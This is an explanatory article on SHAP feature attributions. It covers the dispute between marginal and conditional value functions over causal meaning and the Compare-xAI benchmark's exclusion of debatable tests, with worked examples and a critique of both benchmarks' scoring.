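# Undebatable tests for Shapley-value explanations and the dispute over the causal meaning of SHAP values

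## Shapley values, missing features and the language of causation

SHAP values divide a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs. Suppose a bank's model predicts a 30 percent risk of default for one applicant, while its average prediction for all applicants is 10 percent. The SHAP values divide the 20-point difference among the inputs. Low income and youth might each add points, while a steady job might subtract a few. SHAP stands for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members.

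Researchers agree on the arithmetic behind SHAP values but disagree on what the values mean. Some read a SHAP value as the effect of an input on the model's output. Others want it to identify causes in the world, such as whether a steadier job would make a loan applicant a safer borrower. Still others deny that it supports either kind of causal claim. The dispute matters when grading explanation methods. Compare-xAI, a benchmark of such methods, includes only tests in which two opposite explanations cannot both be correct, and its example of what this rule excludes is the causal reading of SHAP values.

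A feature is one input to a model, such as age or income. A model, written f, is a rule that turns a list of feature values into a number, and it is usually fitted to past data. An attribution is the number an explanation method gives one feature as its share of the model's prediction.

Even in a linear model, an attribution needs a baseline for comparison. The prediction is a sum of coefficients times feature values. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that using each product as the feature's attribution implicitly compares the feature's value with zero, which can be arbitrary. In their example, a linear model takes in height, weight and gender. Gender gets an attribution of zero for a male subject if the data code men as 0, but −10 for the same man under an equivalent model if the data code men as 1. SHAP avoids this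 particular problem by comparing with the model's average prediction.

### Shares by order of arrival

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. One of his examples is a market where a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. Suppose one player owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and the three walk into a room in random order. Whoever completes a pair on arrival earns the dollar.

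There are six possible orders. The owner of the left glove completes a pair in every order except the two in which that player comes first, so the expected earnings are 4/6 of a dollar. A right-glove owner earns the dollar only by arriving second, straight after the left glove, which happens in one order of the six. The shares are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and they add up to the dollar. (Under pure competition the price of a right glove would drop to zero. The Shapley value leaves its owners a little for their bargaining power.)

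The general formula does the same for any number of players, d. Write v(S) for what a group S can earn by itself. The share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is a weight, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give its meaning: it is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. For a right-glove owner the only group that matters is the left glove alone, with weight 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, as before.

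Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute alike receive equal shares, a player who never adds anything receives nothing, and when two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied this result to explaining predictions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. The features are the players, and the total to divide is the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. They showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values satisfy three conditions similar to Shapley's.

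Study participants also divided credit in two stories. In one, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. In the other, three men earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The participants' divisions matched SHAP much better than they matched two rival methods. This is decent evidence that averaging over orders agrees with common intuition. It doesn't help settle the dispute over causes, because in both stories it is obvious what the total would be without a given symptom or man, and with real models this can't be taken for granted.

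### What a model predicts when inputs are missing

Most models need a value for every input, so a feature cannot be left out of a model the way a player can be left out of a glove market. To apply Shapley's formula, someone has to supply a value function v(S), which is a rule for what the model is taken to predict when only the features in S are known. The uniqueness proofs hold once v is fixed, but they do not show which v to choose.

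Older methods trained a separate model for every subset of features, but the number of models doubles with each added feature, and the result explains a whole family of models rather than the one in use. Another option is to replace each missing feature with a fixed value, which has the same problem as using zero. Most current methods instead replace the missing features many times with values drawn from data and average the predictions. Two ways of drawing these values are most common.

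Write k for the values of the known features and R for the missing ones, which vary at random.

- **Marginal SHAP** uses v(S) = E[ f(k, R) ], where E denotes an average and R follows its overall distribution, whatever k may be.
- **Conditional SHAP** uses v(S) = E[ f(k, R) | k ], where R follows its distribution among cases that share the known values k.

If a bank applicant is 20 and their years of employment are missing, the marginal rule fills in employment histories from all applicants, including people near retirement. It therefore runs the model on a 20-year-old with 35 years of work experience, an impossible combination known as an off-manifold input. The conditional rule draws only on the histories of 20-year-olds. This keeps the cases realistic but makes estimation hard, because for each subset of features one must learn how the other features are distributed given the subset's values,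 and few records may match those values.

The two rules agree when the features are independent, but they give different results when the features are dependent. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use the linear model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1, and explain the input (1, 1, 1). Marginal SHAP gives the coefficients, (1, 2, 3), however strongly the features are correlated. Conditional SHAP gives a different result if x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ. When x₂ is added before x₃, it contributes 2 from its own term and 3ρ from the change in the expected value of x₃. When it is added after x₃, it contributes only 2 − 2ρ. The average is 2 + ρ/2, and the same reasoning gives x₃ a share of 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, both shares approach 2.5, even though the coefficients are 2 and 3.

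Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation, but because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they approximated them by the marginal expectation, assuming that features are independent. Much of the later argument grew out of this approximation. Some readers saw it as a shortcut that needed repair, while others thought Lundberg and Lee had arrived at the correct definition by accident.

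The ambiguity persists in the software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, default to the marginal rule. The SHAP package's documentation is more exact: the program applies the marginal rule if the user supplies background data, and otherwise follows the branches of the trees, weighting them by how many training examples went down each. Sarpong and Commey class this second procedure as a kind of conditional expectation. Two analysts can therefore run the same package on the same model with different arguments and report different "SHAP values".

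Many papers add to the confusion by calling the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational", terms that come from causal inference.

### Seeing and doing

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Pearl (2019), in *Section in Stuart Russell’s Chapter 13 Probabilistic Reasoning*, explains the idea with a garden sprinkler. The season influences whether the sprinkler runs and whether it rains. Sprinkler and rain each make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery:

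season → sprinkler → wet pavement → slippery pavement
season → rain → wet pavement

This example contains each type of variable that later arguments depend on. The season is a confounder of the sprinkler and slipperiness because it affects both, which links them by a route other than the sprinkler's own effect. The wet pavement is a mediator because the sprinkler makes the ground slippery only by making it wet. It is also a collider, a variable with two causes that become associated once its value is held fixed. Within a single season, the sprinkler and rain may be unrelated, but if we know that the pavement is wet and then learn that the sprinkler was off, rain becomes the likely explanation.

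Pearl's do-operator distinguishes forcing a value from observing it. If we see that the sprinkler is on, we may infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but we can't infer either if we switched it on ourselves. In the causal graph, do(sprinkler = on) deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler and leaves everything else in place.

Suppose half the days fall in a dry season and half in a wet one. Rain falls on 10 percent of dry-season days and 60 percent of wet-season days, while the sprinkler runs on 80 percent of dry-season days and 20 percent of wet-season days. The pavement is slippery if it rained or the sprinkler ran. Among days on which we see the sprinkler off, four in five belong to the wet season, so the pavement is slippery on 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 percent of them. If we turn the sprinkler off every day, each season still accounts for half the days, so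 the pavement is slippery on 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 percent of them. The first figure is 15 points higher because it gives more weight to the wet season. Pearl calls the second calculation adjustment, which means finding the probability within each season and then averaging over the seasons as they normally occur.

Data alone cannot determine which way the arrows in a causal diagram should point. A diagram with an arrow from fire to smoke fits a table of fires and smoke exactly as well as one with the arrow reversed. We prefer the arrow from fire to smoke because we know that putting out the fire stops the smoke, but clearing the smoke does not stop the fire.

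The two value functions differ as seeing differs from doing. Conditional SHAP averages over the missing features as they occur alongside the known values, as in the 50 percent figure. Marginal SHAP averages over them in their ordinary proportions, as in the 35 percent figure. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show that the marginal value function equals the expected output under do(known features = k), and they conclude that it is the right one. But their do-operator acts on the program's inputs, which they keep formally apart from the real features of the person or object, and the only causal knowledge they need is that a program's inputs cause its output. Setting "years of employment" to 35 in this sense means typing 35 into a field, not changing how long someone has worked. Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer the word "marginal"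 to "interventional" because the latter could mean either.

### A copied feature

The smallest case in which the two versions part has two features, each either 0 or 1. The second always equals the first, and both values have probability 1/2. The model ignores the second feature altogether:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

Janzing and colleagues use this example. Here the input to explain is (1, 1). The model outputs 1 and its average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the two features is 1/2. The formula requires v for each of the four groups of known features.

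| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the row where just x₂ = 1 is known. The marginal rule draws x₁ from its overall distribution and gets 0 half the time, so the average is 1/2. The conditional rule draws x₁ only from cases where x₂ = 1, and x₁ is also 1 in all of those cases, so the average is 1.

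Two features can arrive in two orders. If x₁ comes first, it raises the prediction from 1/2 to 1 under either rule, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it adds nothing under the marginal rule, and x₁ then adds 1/2. Under the conditional rule, x₂ adds 1/2 because its value reveals that of x₁, and x₁ then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders, marginal SHAP gives (1/2, 0) and conditional SHAP gives (1/4, 1/4).

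So conditional SHAP credits a feature that the model never reads. This violates what the literature calls the dummy property, which requires that a feature the model never uses receive an attribution of zero. It is still consistent with Shapley's own condition that a player who adds nothing receives nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that Shapley's condition concerns the game v, while the dummy property concerns the model f. In the conditional game, x₂ adds 1/2 whenever it arrives first, even though it does nothing inside f.

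Marginal SHAP also behaves oddly here, because it runs the model on the input (0, 1), which never occurs. Replacing the model with f = x₂, or with the average of x₁ and x₂, leaves the predictions unchanged on every input that can occur. Yet the marginal SHAP values change to (0, 1/2) for f = x₂ and (1/4, 1/4) for the average, while the conditional SHAP values are (1/4, 1/4) for all three models. People can reasonably disagree about whether an explanation should distinguish models that never differ in practice, and we can't settle that by calculation.

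### Three questions an attribution might answer

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if one asks what each person wanted to know. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) ask what it would mean for a feature to have no importance. They find several meanings and treat them as "different scientific questions rather than competing estimates of a single underlying quantity". Three of these meanings correspond closely to questions that someone might use a SHAP value to answer.

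The model-level reading interprets an attribution as how changing an input to the program would change its output. A feature is irrelevant in this sense if one could rewrite f without it. In the copied example, x₂ is irrelevant and x₁ is not, which matches the marginal SHAP values.

A different question is what a feature's value lets us infer about that output. The two copies must be equally informative, but how much each adds depends on what we already know. Either copy alone reveals the output completely, and once we have one, the other adds nothing. Raskutti and colleagues describe a strict test, which they call conditional, that counts a feature as relevant only if it adds information beyond all the others. Under this test both copies are irrelevant, including the one that the model reads. The conditional SHAP value of 1/4 is the average of 1/2, for the copy that arrives first, and 0,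 for the copy that arrives second. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the strict test and the rewriting test identify the same irrelevant features when the features fully determine the outcome and no feature is redundant, given some regularity conditions. That result does not apply here, because each copy is completely redundant given the other.

On the world-level reading, a SHAP value states how changing the real quantity would change the real outcome. Suppose a program predicts fire from smoke. Changing the smoke reading changes the program's output, so smoke gets all the credit on the model-level reading. Smoke is also excellent evidence of what the program will output. But clearing the smoke would not stop the fire. Raskutti and colleagues show that the same features are irrelevant by association and by causation if their values are assigned at random, as in a randomized trial. Most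 data that models learn from do not come from such trials, so someone has to supply causal knowledge from outside the data.

This last question has no answer in the copied example as it stands. The example contains a program and two features but no real outcome, and the data look the same whether X₂ copies X₁, X₁ copies X₂, or both follow an unmeasured variable.

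## The benchmark rule that leaves out debatable tests

A benchmark of explanation methods needs correct answers to score them against, and these can be hard to find. In the copied-feature example, the copy that the model ignores should get a share of either zero or 1/4, depending on the question. *Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) runs popular explanation methods, including SHAP, through small tests collected from earlier papers. One of its selection rules excludes cases like this, where the correct answer is open to dispute.

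Two of the four researchers worked in the car industry, at the engineering firm IDIADA and at Porsche, and the other two worked at German universities. They wanted to help data scientists who face a growing number of explanation methods and often misread their output.

### A test made of cough and fever

A functional test consists of a dataset, a model and an assertion about what a correct explanation must show. The term comes from software engineering, where testers run a program from end to end without looking at its parts. A failed test counts against the whole method and does not locate the error inside it. The first version of the preprint, *Do We Need Another Explainable AI Method?* (2022), used the term "unit tests".

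*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the standard example, which was meant to expose a flaw in older ways of explaining decision trees. Its first tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both cough and fever, and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average prediction is 20, which leaves 60 points to divide between the symptoms for a patient with both. The two symptoms affect the prediction equally, so SHAP gives each 30. The older Saabas method follows the patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. This tree splits on fever first, which raises the average from 20 to 40, and then on cough, which raises it from 40 to 80. Fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40 only because of the order of the splits.

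The second tree adds 10 points for a cough, which raises the average score to 25 and the same patient's score to 90. It splits first on cough, which moves the prediction from 25 to 50, and then on fever, which moves it to 90. Cough now matters more than before, yet its Saabas share drops from 40 to 25. SHAP averages over both feature orders and gives cough 35 and fever 30. Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points in the first tree, and an equal split was the most common answer.

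Belaid and colleagues turn each tree into a test. They train a model on 20,000 synthetic records and apply an explanation method to it. In the first test, the method gets full marks if it gives the two symptoms equal importance and no marks if the values differ by more than one unit. In the second, it passes if it ranks cough above fever. Both tests avoid the dispute over missing features because the symptoms are independent in these data, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree.

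### Rules for admitting a test

Belaid and colleagues state the rule against debatable tests in the October 2022 preprint. They exclude a test if "2 opposite explanations could be considered correct given the same setup", meaning the same dataset and model. Their example is "the causal explanation of the SHAP values", for which they cite Janzing and colleagues.

They don't spell out the two opposite explanations, but the two shares for the unused copy, zero and 1/4, are such a pair, so a test that required zero would break the rule. A test of the world-level reading would have a bigger problem, because the setup under the rule is only the dataset and the model, and these don't determine which real quantities cause which.

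In the preprint's survey of earlier work, Belaid and colleagues warn that researchers can contest the answer a test treats as correct. Their example is again the causal explanation of Shapley values. They cite two more papers on the dispute, Kumar and colleagues (2020) for the causal explanation and Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) as having considered it false. These citations are a poor guide to who holds which view, since the paper by Kumar and colleagues is titled *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, which suggests criticism rather than a defence.

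Other rules keep the scores easy to interpret. Each test must check a single requirement, so that a method doesn't lose marks twice for one fault. For example, Sundararajan and Najmi published one counterexample to the dummy property and another to linearity, which requires the explanations of two models to add up to the explanation of their sum. Belaid and colleagues traced both failures to the influence of the data distribution, so they implemented only the first counterexample. They also discard tests that repeat others.

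The benchmark includes only tests from published papers, on the grounds that other researchers have already discussed and criticised them. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on debatable tests. According to the preprint itself, researchers often publish tests to show how their new method improves on earlier ones, so a published test may well favour its inventor's idea of a good explanation.

Finally, a test may not require exact values. It can require one feature to rank highest, to have a negative attribution or to have the same attribution as another, and it can require useless inputs to receive zero attribution. In a test with images of handwritten digits, for instance, some pixels near the edge are black in every image, and the score is the proportion of these pixels that the method identifies as irrelevant. Such requirements make it possible to compare methods with different scales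 and baselines, but a method can pass despite large errors. In the second cough-and-fever test, a method that gave cough 64 points and fever 1 would pass, as would one that gave them 35 and 30.

### Whose fault is a failed test?

The best argument for leaving out debatable tests is that a failed test should reveal a fault in the method. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes one way this can go wrong. An explanation may score badly because it is faulty or because the model did not learn what the tester assumed. This problem affects every type of evaluation the paper considers except those that extract the correct explanation from an interpretable model.

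For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build small neural networks by hand, so they know exactly what each one computes. Belaid and colleagues mostly train their models, though they report that the models always learn the intended pattern.

A third reason a method can fail a test is that people disagree about which question it should answer, and building the model by hand does not remove this problem. Suppose conditional SHAP fails the test with the copied feature. The model is completely known and the method has computed exactly what its designers intended, so the failure shows only that the tester and the designers wanted to know different things. The only way to repair the method would be to make it answer the tester's question instead. Excluding the test keeps this kind of failure out of the scores, so a bad score on cough and fever counts against a method whichever value function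 one prefers.

Requiring exact answers can bring the dispute back even when the features are independent. Lee and colleagues test cancellation, among other patterns. In their medical illustration, a normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk of death, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. An explanation could give the temperature and the drug zero each, or equal and opposite amounts. Both answers add up to the same prediction, so a benchmark that requires exact numbers has to pick one by convention.

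Leaving out debatable tests makes a benchmark less useful, though, because practitioners most need advice when features are correlated, as they are in most real data. If a benchmark follows the rule strictly, a bank can't use it to decide which version suits income and years of employment. Belaid and colleagues may or may not have followed the rule that strictly.

### Choosing a truth instead

The older benchmark xAI-Bench takes the opposite approach. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) generate artificial data from known distributions, which lets them compute conditional averages exactly instead of estimating them from a few matching records. They score methods on five metrics. The one closest to this dispute, GT-Shapley, is the correlation between a method's attributions and the "ground-truth" Shapley values.

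Liu and colleagues define the value function behind that ground truth by the conditional rule but also offer the marginal one, and the choice affects a program's score. For the linear model with coefficients 1, 2 and 3, a program that computes marginal SHAP without error outputs (1, 2, 3). If the second and third features are almost perfectly correlated, the conditional values are close to (1, 2.5, 2.5). The program's output then has a correlation of only about 0.87 with the conditional values, compared with 1 for the marginal values.

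Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the best choice depends on the application. They recommend the marginal rule for explaining why a model denied a loan and the conditional rule for explaining "the causal features" in a drug response. The first recommendation fits the model-level reading well, but the second is harder to accept because conditional SHAP also credits features that are merely correlated with a cause.

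Belaid and colleagues object that a model's true explanation may differ from the reference values in xAI-Bench, and that a low score doesn't show whether a method failed in one case or is sensitive to the data distribution in general. Both criticisms are fair, but a benchmark with an explicit target can measure how far a method misses it, which a test of patterns can't do. It is also the natural tool for someone who has already chosen a value function and wants to know which program computes it best.

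### Scores for a typical user

Belaid and colleagues run each experiment once, without fixing the random seed, and leave every method on its default settings. They do this to imitate ordinary use, citing research that found data scientists over-trust and misuse explanation tools. The benchmark therefore tests each software package as shipped, and a package might score higher with better settings. With TreeSHAP, the settings also determine which value function the benchmark tests.

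Running everything only once lets chance affect the scores. Belaid and colleagues reply that averaging over many tests keeps the results stable, but a method is eligible for only about 12 tests on average. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026), who compared five explanation methods with xAI-Bench, concluded that a robust evaluation requires repeated runs with different seeds.

The scores come in three levels. Researchers can see a mark between 0 and 1 for every test. Practitioners see averages for five categories:

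- fidelity, or whether the explanation reflects the model
- fragility, or resistance to deliberate manipulation
- stability under small changes in the data or model
- simplicity, or whether users can easily reason from the explanation
- stress, or performance with large inputs

Everyone else can use a single "comprehensibility" score, which averages the category scores. It is meant to reflect the extra work each failed test creates for the user, such as repeating a run several times and averaging the results.

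The preprint covers more than 16 methods and 22 tests. The table gives some of its results as percentages, with the last column recalculated from the category scores. KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values for any type of model, LIME fits a simple model to the predictions around one input, and MAPLE combines local linear models with ensembles of decision trees.

| Method | Fidelity | Fragility | Stability | Simplicity | Stress | Published score | Average with zeros counted |
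|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 89.0 | 0 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 40.9 | 82.0 | 65.6 |
| KernelSHAP | 100 | 11.1 | 85.6 | 100 | 100 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Exact Shapley values | 100 | 11.1 | 84.3 | 100 | none | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| MAPLE | 60.0 | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 25.5 | 49.2 | 39.3 |
| Random numbers | 12.9 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 31.7 | 25.4 |

LIME has the highest published score of the twelve entries in the preprint's results, but only because the average leaves out its zero for fragility. With the zero included, LIME falls to eighth. The averages for MAPLE and the random baseline also leave out a zero, so the calculation apparently treated zeros as missing values. Missing categories also distort the ranking. KernelSHAP outscores the exact Shapley values it approximates, mainly because the exact method has no stress score. Over the four categories they share, the two score almost the same,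 at 74.2 and 73.9.

The oddest result is in the fragility column, where random numbers beat every serious method in the table. The test uses records of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, and a model built to hide its racial bias. The model gives biased predictions for records in the dataset and fair ones for any other input. KernelSHAP and LIME feed the model altered records, which are mostly not in the dataset, so they mainly get the fair predictions and rank race too low. Such off-manifold inputs are a practical danger for anyone auditing a model whose owner wants to hide its behavior.

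Rankings also change from one benchmark to another. MAPLE does poorly in Compare-xAI, but Alkhonini and Fkih found that it outperformed Shapley-based methods on xAI-Bench when features were highly correlated. They also found that correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did.

The version of Compare-xAI published in 2023 is smaller, with 13 methods and 11 tests in four categories. It drops the simplicity category, moves the test for an unused feature to fidelity, and adds a test with two perfectly correlated features.

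Belaid and colleagues intended to re-evaluate methods continuously as the software changed. The Compare-xAI website is meant to help visitors choose a method and learn its limits. But according to *Karim-53/Compare-xAI*, an entry in Good First Issue's directory of open-source projects, the code was last updated on 19 January 2024, and 16 issues remain open. Visitors who use the site's scores to choose a method are therefore probably relying on results for old versions of the software.

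## The view that SHAP values state causes of the model's output

Compare-xAI leaves out the causal reading of SHAP values because people dispute it. Defenders of the model-level reading think their part of the dispute has an answer, because a program's inputs cause its output and anyone who can run the program can change the inputs and see what happens. On this view, marginal SHAP values summarize the results of many such experiments.

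### Randomizing a program's inputs

Datta, Sen and Zick developed this idea in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), a year before SHAP appeared. In one of their examples, a program screens job applicants for a moving company. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, and both correlate with the hiring decisions and with each other. A company that selects for lifting ability might be able to plead business necessity, so it matters which of the two the program uses.

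An analyst can settle this with an experiment but not with correlations. Suppose the program approves 20 percent of women. The analyst randomizes the gender on every woman's record and finds that the number of approvals stays the same. Randomizing lifting ability instead increases women's hiring by 20 percent. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences the decisions about women but gender does not.

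Datta and colleagues define the influence of an input as a difference:

influence of input i = Q(original records) − Q(records with input i redrawn)

Here Q is the quantity the analyst wants to explain, such as one person's result, a group's approval rate or the gap between two groups. The new values come from the input's overall distribution, regardless of the rest of the record, so this breaks the correlation between gender and lifting ability.

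Changing one input at a time is often not enough to reveal an input's influence. If a program says yes only to people who are old and have a high income, changing either input alone leaves the answer at no for a young person with a low income. Datta and colleagues examined 19,537 people in census data and found that, for more than half of them, no single input had any influence on the result. They therefore also randomize groups of inputs, and use Shapley's formula to average what each input adds to a group's influence.

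For a single person's result, this gives the same shares as marginal SHAP. Datta and colleagues start from the real record and randomize its inputs one at a time, while marginal SHAP starts with random inputs and sets them to their real values one at a time. The shares match because each order of randomizing the inputs is the reverse of an order of setting them.

To compare their influence measure with correlations, Datta and colleagues trained classifiers on the census data and on a survey of young Americans, once with gender as an input and once without. For a logistic regression on the census data, the correlation between gender and the result was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it. The influence of gender fell from 0.036 to 0, which was certain in advance because redrawing an input that a classifier doesn't have can't change its output. The useful finding is that the correlation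 hardly changed, so an auditor who looked only at correlations could not have told the two classifiers apart.

Datta and colleagues also planted discrimination in the data. They gave people random ZIP codes and, in some of these, assigned a negative result to every member of a protected group. As the share of discriminatory ZIP codes grew, the influence of gender on the census results rose almost linearly. This is a better test because they knew the cause, having planted it. But it doesn't favor the marginal rule over the conditional one, since both would probably register such a strong effect.

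The method can also answer an individual's complaint. One classifier put a 23-year-old man from Vietnam in the low-income group although he had capital gains of over $14,000. The inputs that counted most against him were his marital status, family relationship and education. He might have suspected his ethnicity or origin instead, because only 2.1 percent of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. Another classifier flagged a man as likely to have been arrested although he had no history of drug use or smoking, and the most influential inputs were his race, age and gender.

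A program can discriminate against a group even when group membership has zero influence on its output, because other inputs can stand in for it. In the census data, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between the sexes. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for such stand-ins by training a second classifier to guess a person's group from the Shapley values of the decision. If its guesses are better than chance, the program treats the groups differently.

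### Separating the person from the record

Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that Datta and colleagues' paper contains all their ideas, at least implicitly. They add an argument about SHAP. By 2019 other researchers were trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation. Janzing and colleagues wanted to persuade them that the official definition was wrong and that the approximation, which took less computation, was right.

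They begin with confounding, as in the sprinkler example. Suppose that three features, X₁, X₂ and X₃, have a hidden cause Z in common and all influence Y. Adjustment then gives the effect of setting X₁:

E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂, x₃] P(x₂, x₃)

where the sum runs over all values of X₂ and X₃. These two features stay correlated with each other because nobody has interfered with them.

The next step is to treat a person and the person's record as different things. Janzing and colleagues write X̃ for the true features and X for the numbers that the program receives. Normally the record simply copies the person:

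true features X̃ → inputs X → output Y = f(X)

Now choose a set of inputs T and force them to the values x_T. Call the remaining inputs X_R.

1. Forcing the inputs in T deletes the arrows that lead to them from the true features, so they equal x_T whatever the person is like.
2. The remaining inputs still copy their true features. Editing a record doesn't change the person, so these inputs keep their ordinary joint distribution.
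3. The program applies f to whatever it receives.

The expected output is therefore

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_R)]

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* reaches the same result through Pearl's backdoor criterion, a test of whether adjusting for certain variables is enough to find a causal effect.

The main strength of the model-level reading is that its derivation doesn't depend on whether education raises income or family wealth raises both, because those causal relationships all lie upstream of the point where we intervene.

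Each SHAP value is then an average of causal effects on the program's output. For every group T that might come before input i, the effect is the expected output with T and i forced to their actual values, minus the expected output with only T forced. The average does not predict what would happen if someone changed input i alone. For example, if half of all people are old and, independently, half have high incomes, the program that requires both old age and a high income has an average output of 1/4. Its output for a young person with a low income is 0, so each input gets a SHAP value of −1/8, even though changing this person's age alone would leave the output at 0.

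### Credit for inputs the program ignores

If the aim is to explain the program, conditional SHAP makes a mistake whenever it credits an input that the program never reads, as it did with the copied feature. It makes the same mistake on real data. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model to records of 25,535 people in a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, without changing the model, conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit and reduced the importance of the other features. Chen and colleagues think this could be useful for revealing that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its makers removed.

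Shapley's conditions allow a nonzero share for an input that the model f doesn't use, because they apply to the game v and not to f. Janzing and colleagues therefore need the further premise that an explanation should give such an input a share of zero. Marginal SHAP always does this, because fixing an unused input and drawing it at random give the same average output.

### Experiments with linear models

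Janzing and colleagues supported their argument with experiments on linear models, where they could work out each feature's attribution by hand. If f(x) = a₀ + Σ aⱼxⱼ, then

f(x) − E[f(X)] = Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ])

and they took aⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the true attribution of feature j. They computed marginal values with the SHAP package and conditional values with SHAPR, a rival package built to handle dependent features.

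Janzing and colleagues ran two experiments on normally distributed features with random correlations. The first had three features, one with a coefficient of zero, and the second had ten, three with a coefficient of zero. A third experiment used smartphone recordings of people's daily activities, with 561 features and 10,299 records. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and explained its prediction for a random record. They needed only the model's coefficients, so its accuracy didn't matter. In all three experiments, the marginal values came closer to the true attributions.

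In a linear model, fixing feature j changes the marginal value function by aⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), whichever features are already known. This change is therefore the feature's exact marginal SHAP value, as Chen and colleagues also state. The "true" attribution is this same quantity, so the marginal values could differ from it only through estimation error. This also explains why they were most precise for the features with a coefficient of zero, where there is nothing to estimate.

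Some or all of the error in conditional SHAP is the difference between the two definitions. In the earlier model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, perfectly computed conditional values of about 2.5 for two almost identical features would each count as wrong by half a point. A supporter of the conditional rule could take the conditional values as the truth and report the opposite result.

The experiments show that the SHAP package computes marginal values well and that the choice of definition matters for correlated data, but they are not independent evidence for the marginal definition. The attribution aⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) is a natural way to read a linear model because it credits each term to the feature that appears in it, but this argument assumes that the goal is to explain the program's formula.

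Chen and colleagues ran a test that looks more independent. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features once by marginal SHAP values and once by conditional SHAP values. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in the order of each ranking, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking.

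However, the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly its marginal SHAP value. No other ranking could therefore have done better than the marginal one. The test still shows that someone who used the conditional ranking to find out how to change this program's output would waste many of their changes.

### Inputs are not circumstances

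Janzing and colleagues limit their claim to the program, so Y in their argument is the program's output and not a property of the outside world. They point out that the attribute a program predicts may cause the features, as fire causes smoke.

The two claims are easily confused. Chen and colleagues write that marginal SHAP values enabled "interventions on individuals' features" in the loan test, although they changed only numbers in a file. Applicants can't set their age to the average, and a new job may change several of their features at once. Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal rule for debugging and for causal reasoning, implicitly assuming that one can intervene on the features independently. This assumption holds for the inputs to a program, since anyone can type in any combination of numbers, but it often fails for the circumstances those numbers describe.

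Typing in arbitrary combinations of feature values produces off-manifold inputs. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), the last two of whom wrote the original paper with Janzing, concede that a model's behavior on such inputs can make its marginal SHAP values misleading. They keep the do-operator but average only over inputs in a realistic region.

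### What changed in the SHAP software

TreeExplainer is the part of the SHAP package that explains tree-based models. Janzing and colleagues considered its original method a misguided attempt to estimate the conditional expectation better, but they noted in November 2019 that its developers had since changed it. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), TreeExplainer already had an option in January 2019 to treat features as independent, so the change was partly one of emphasis.

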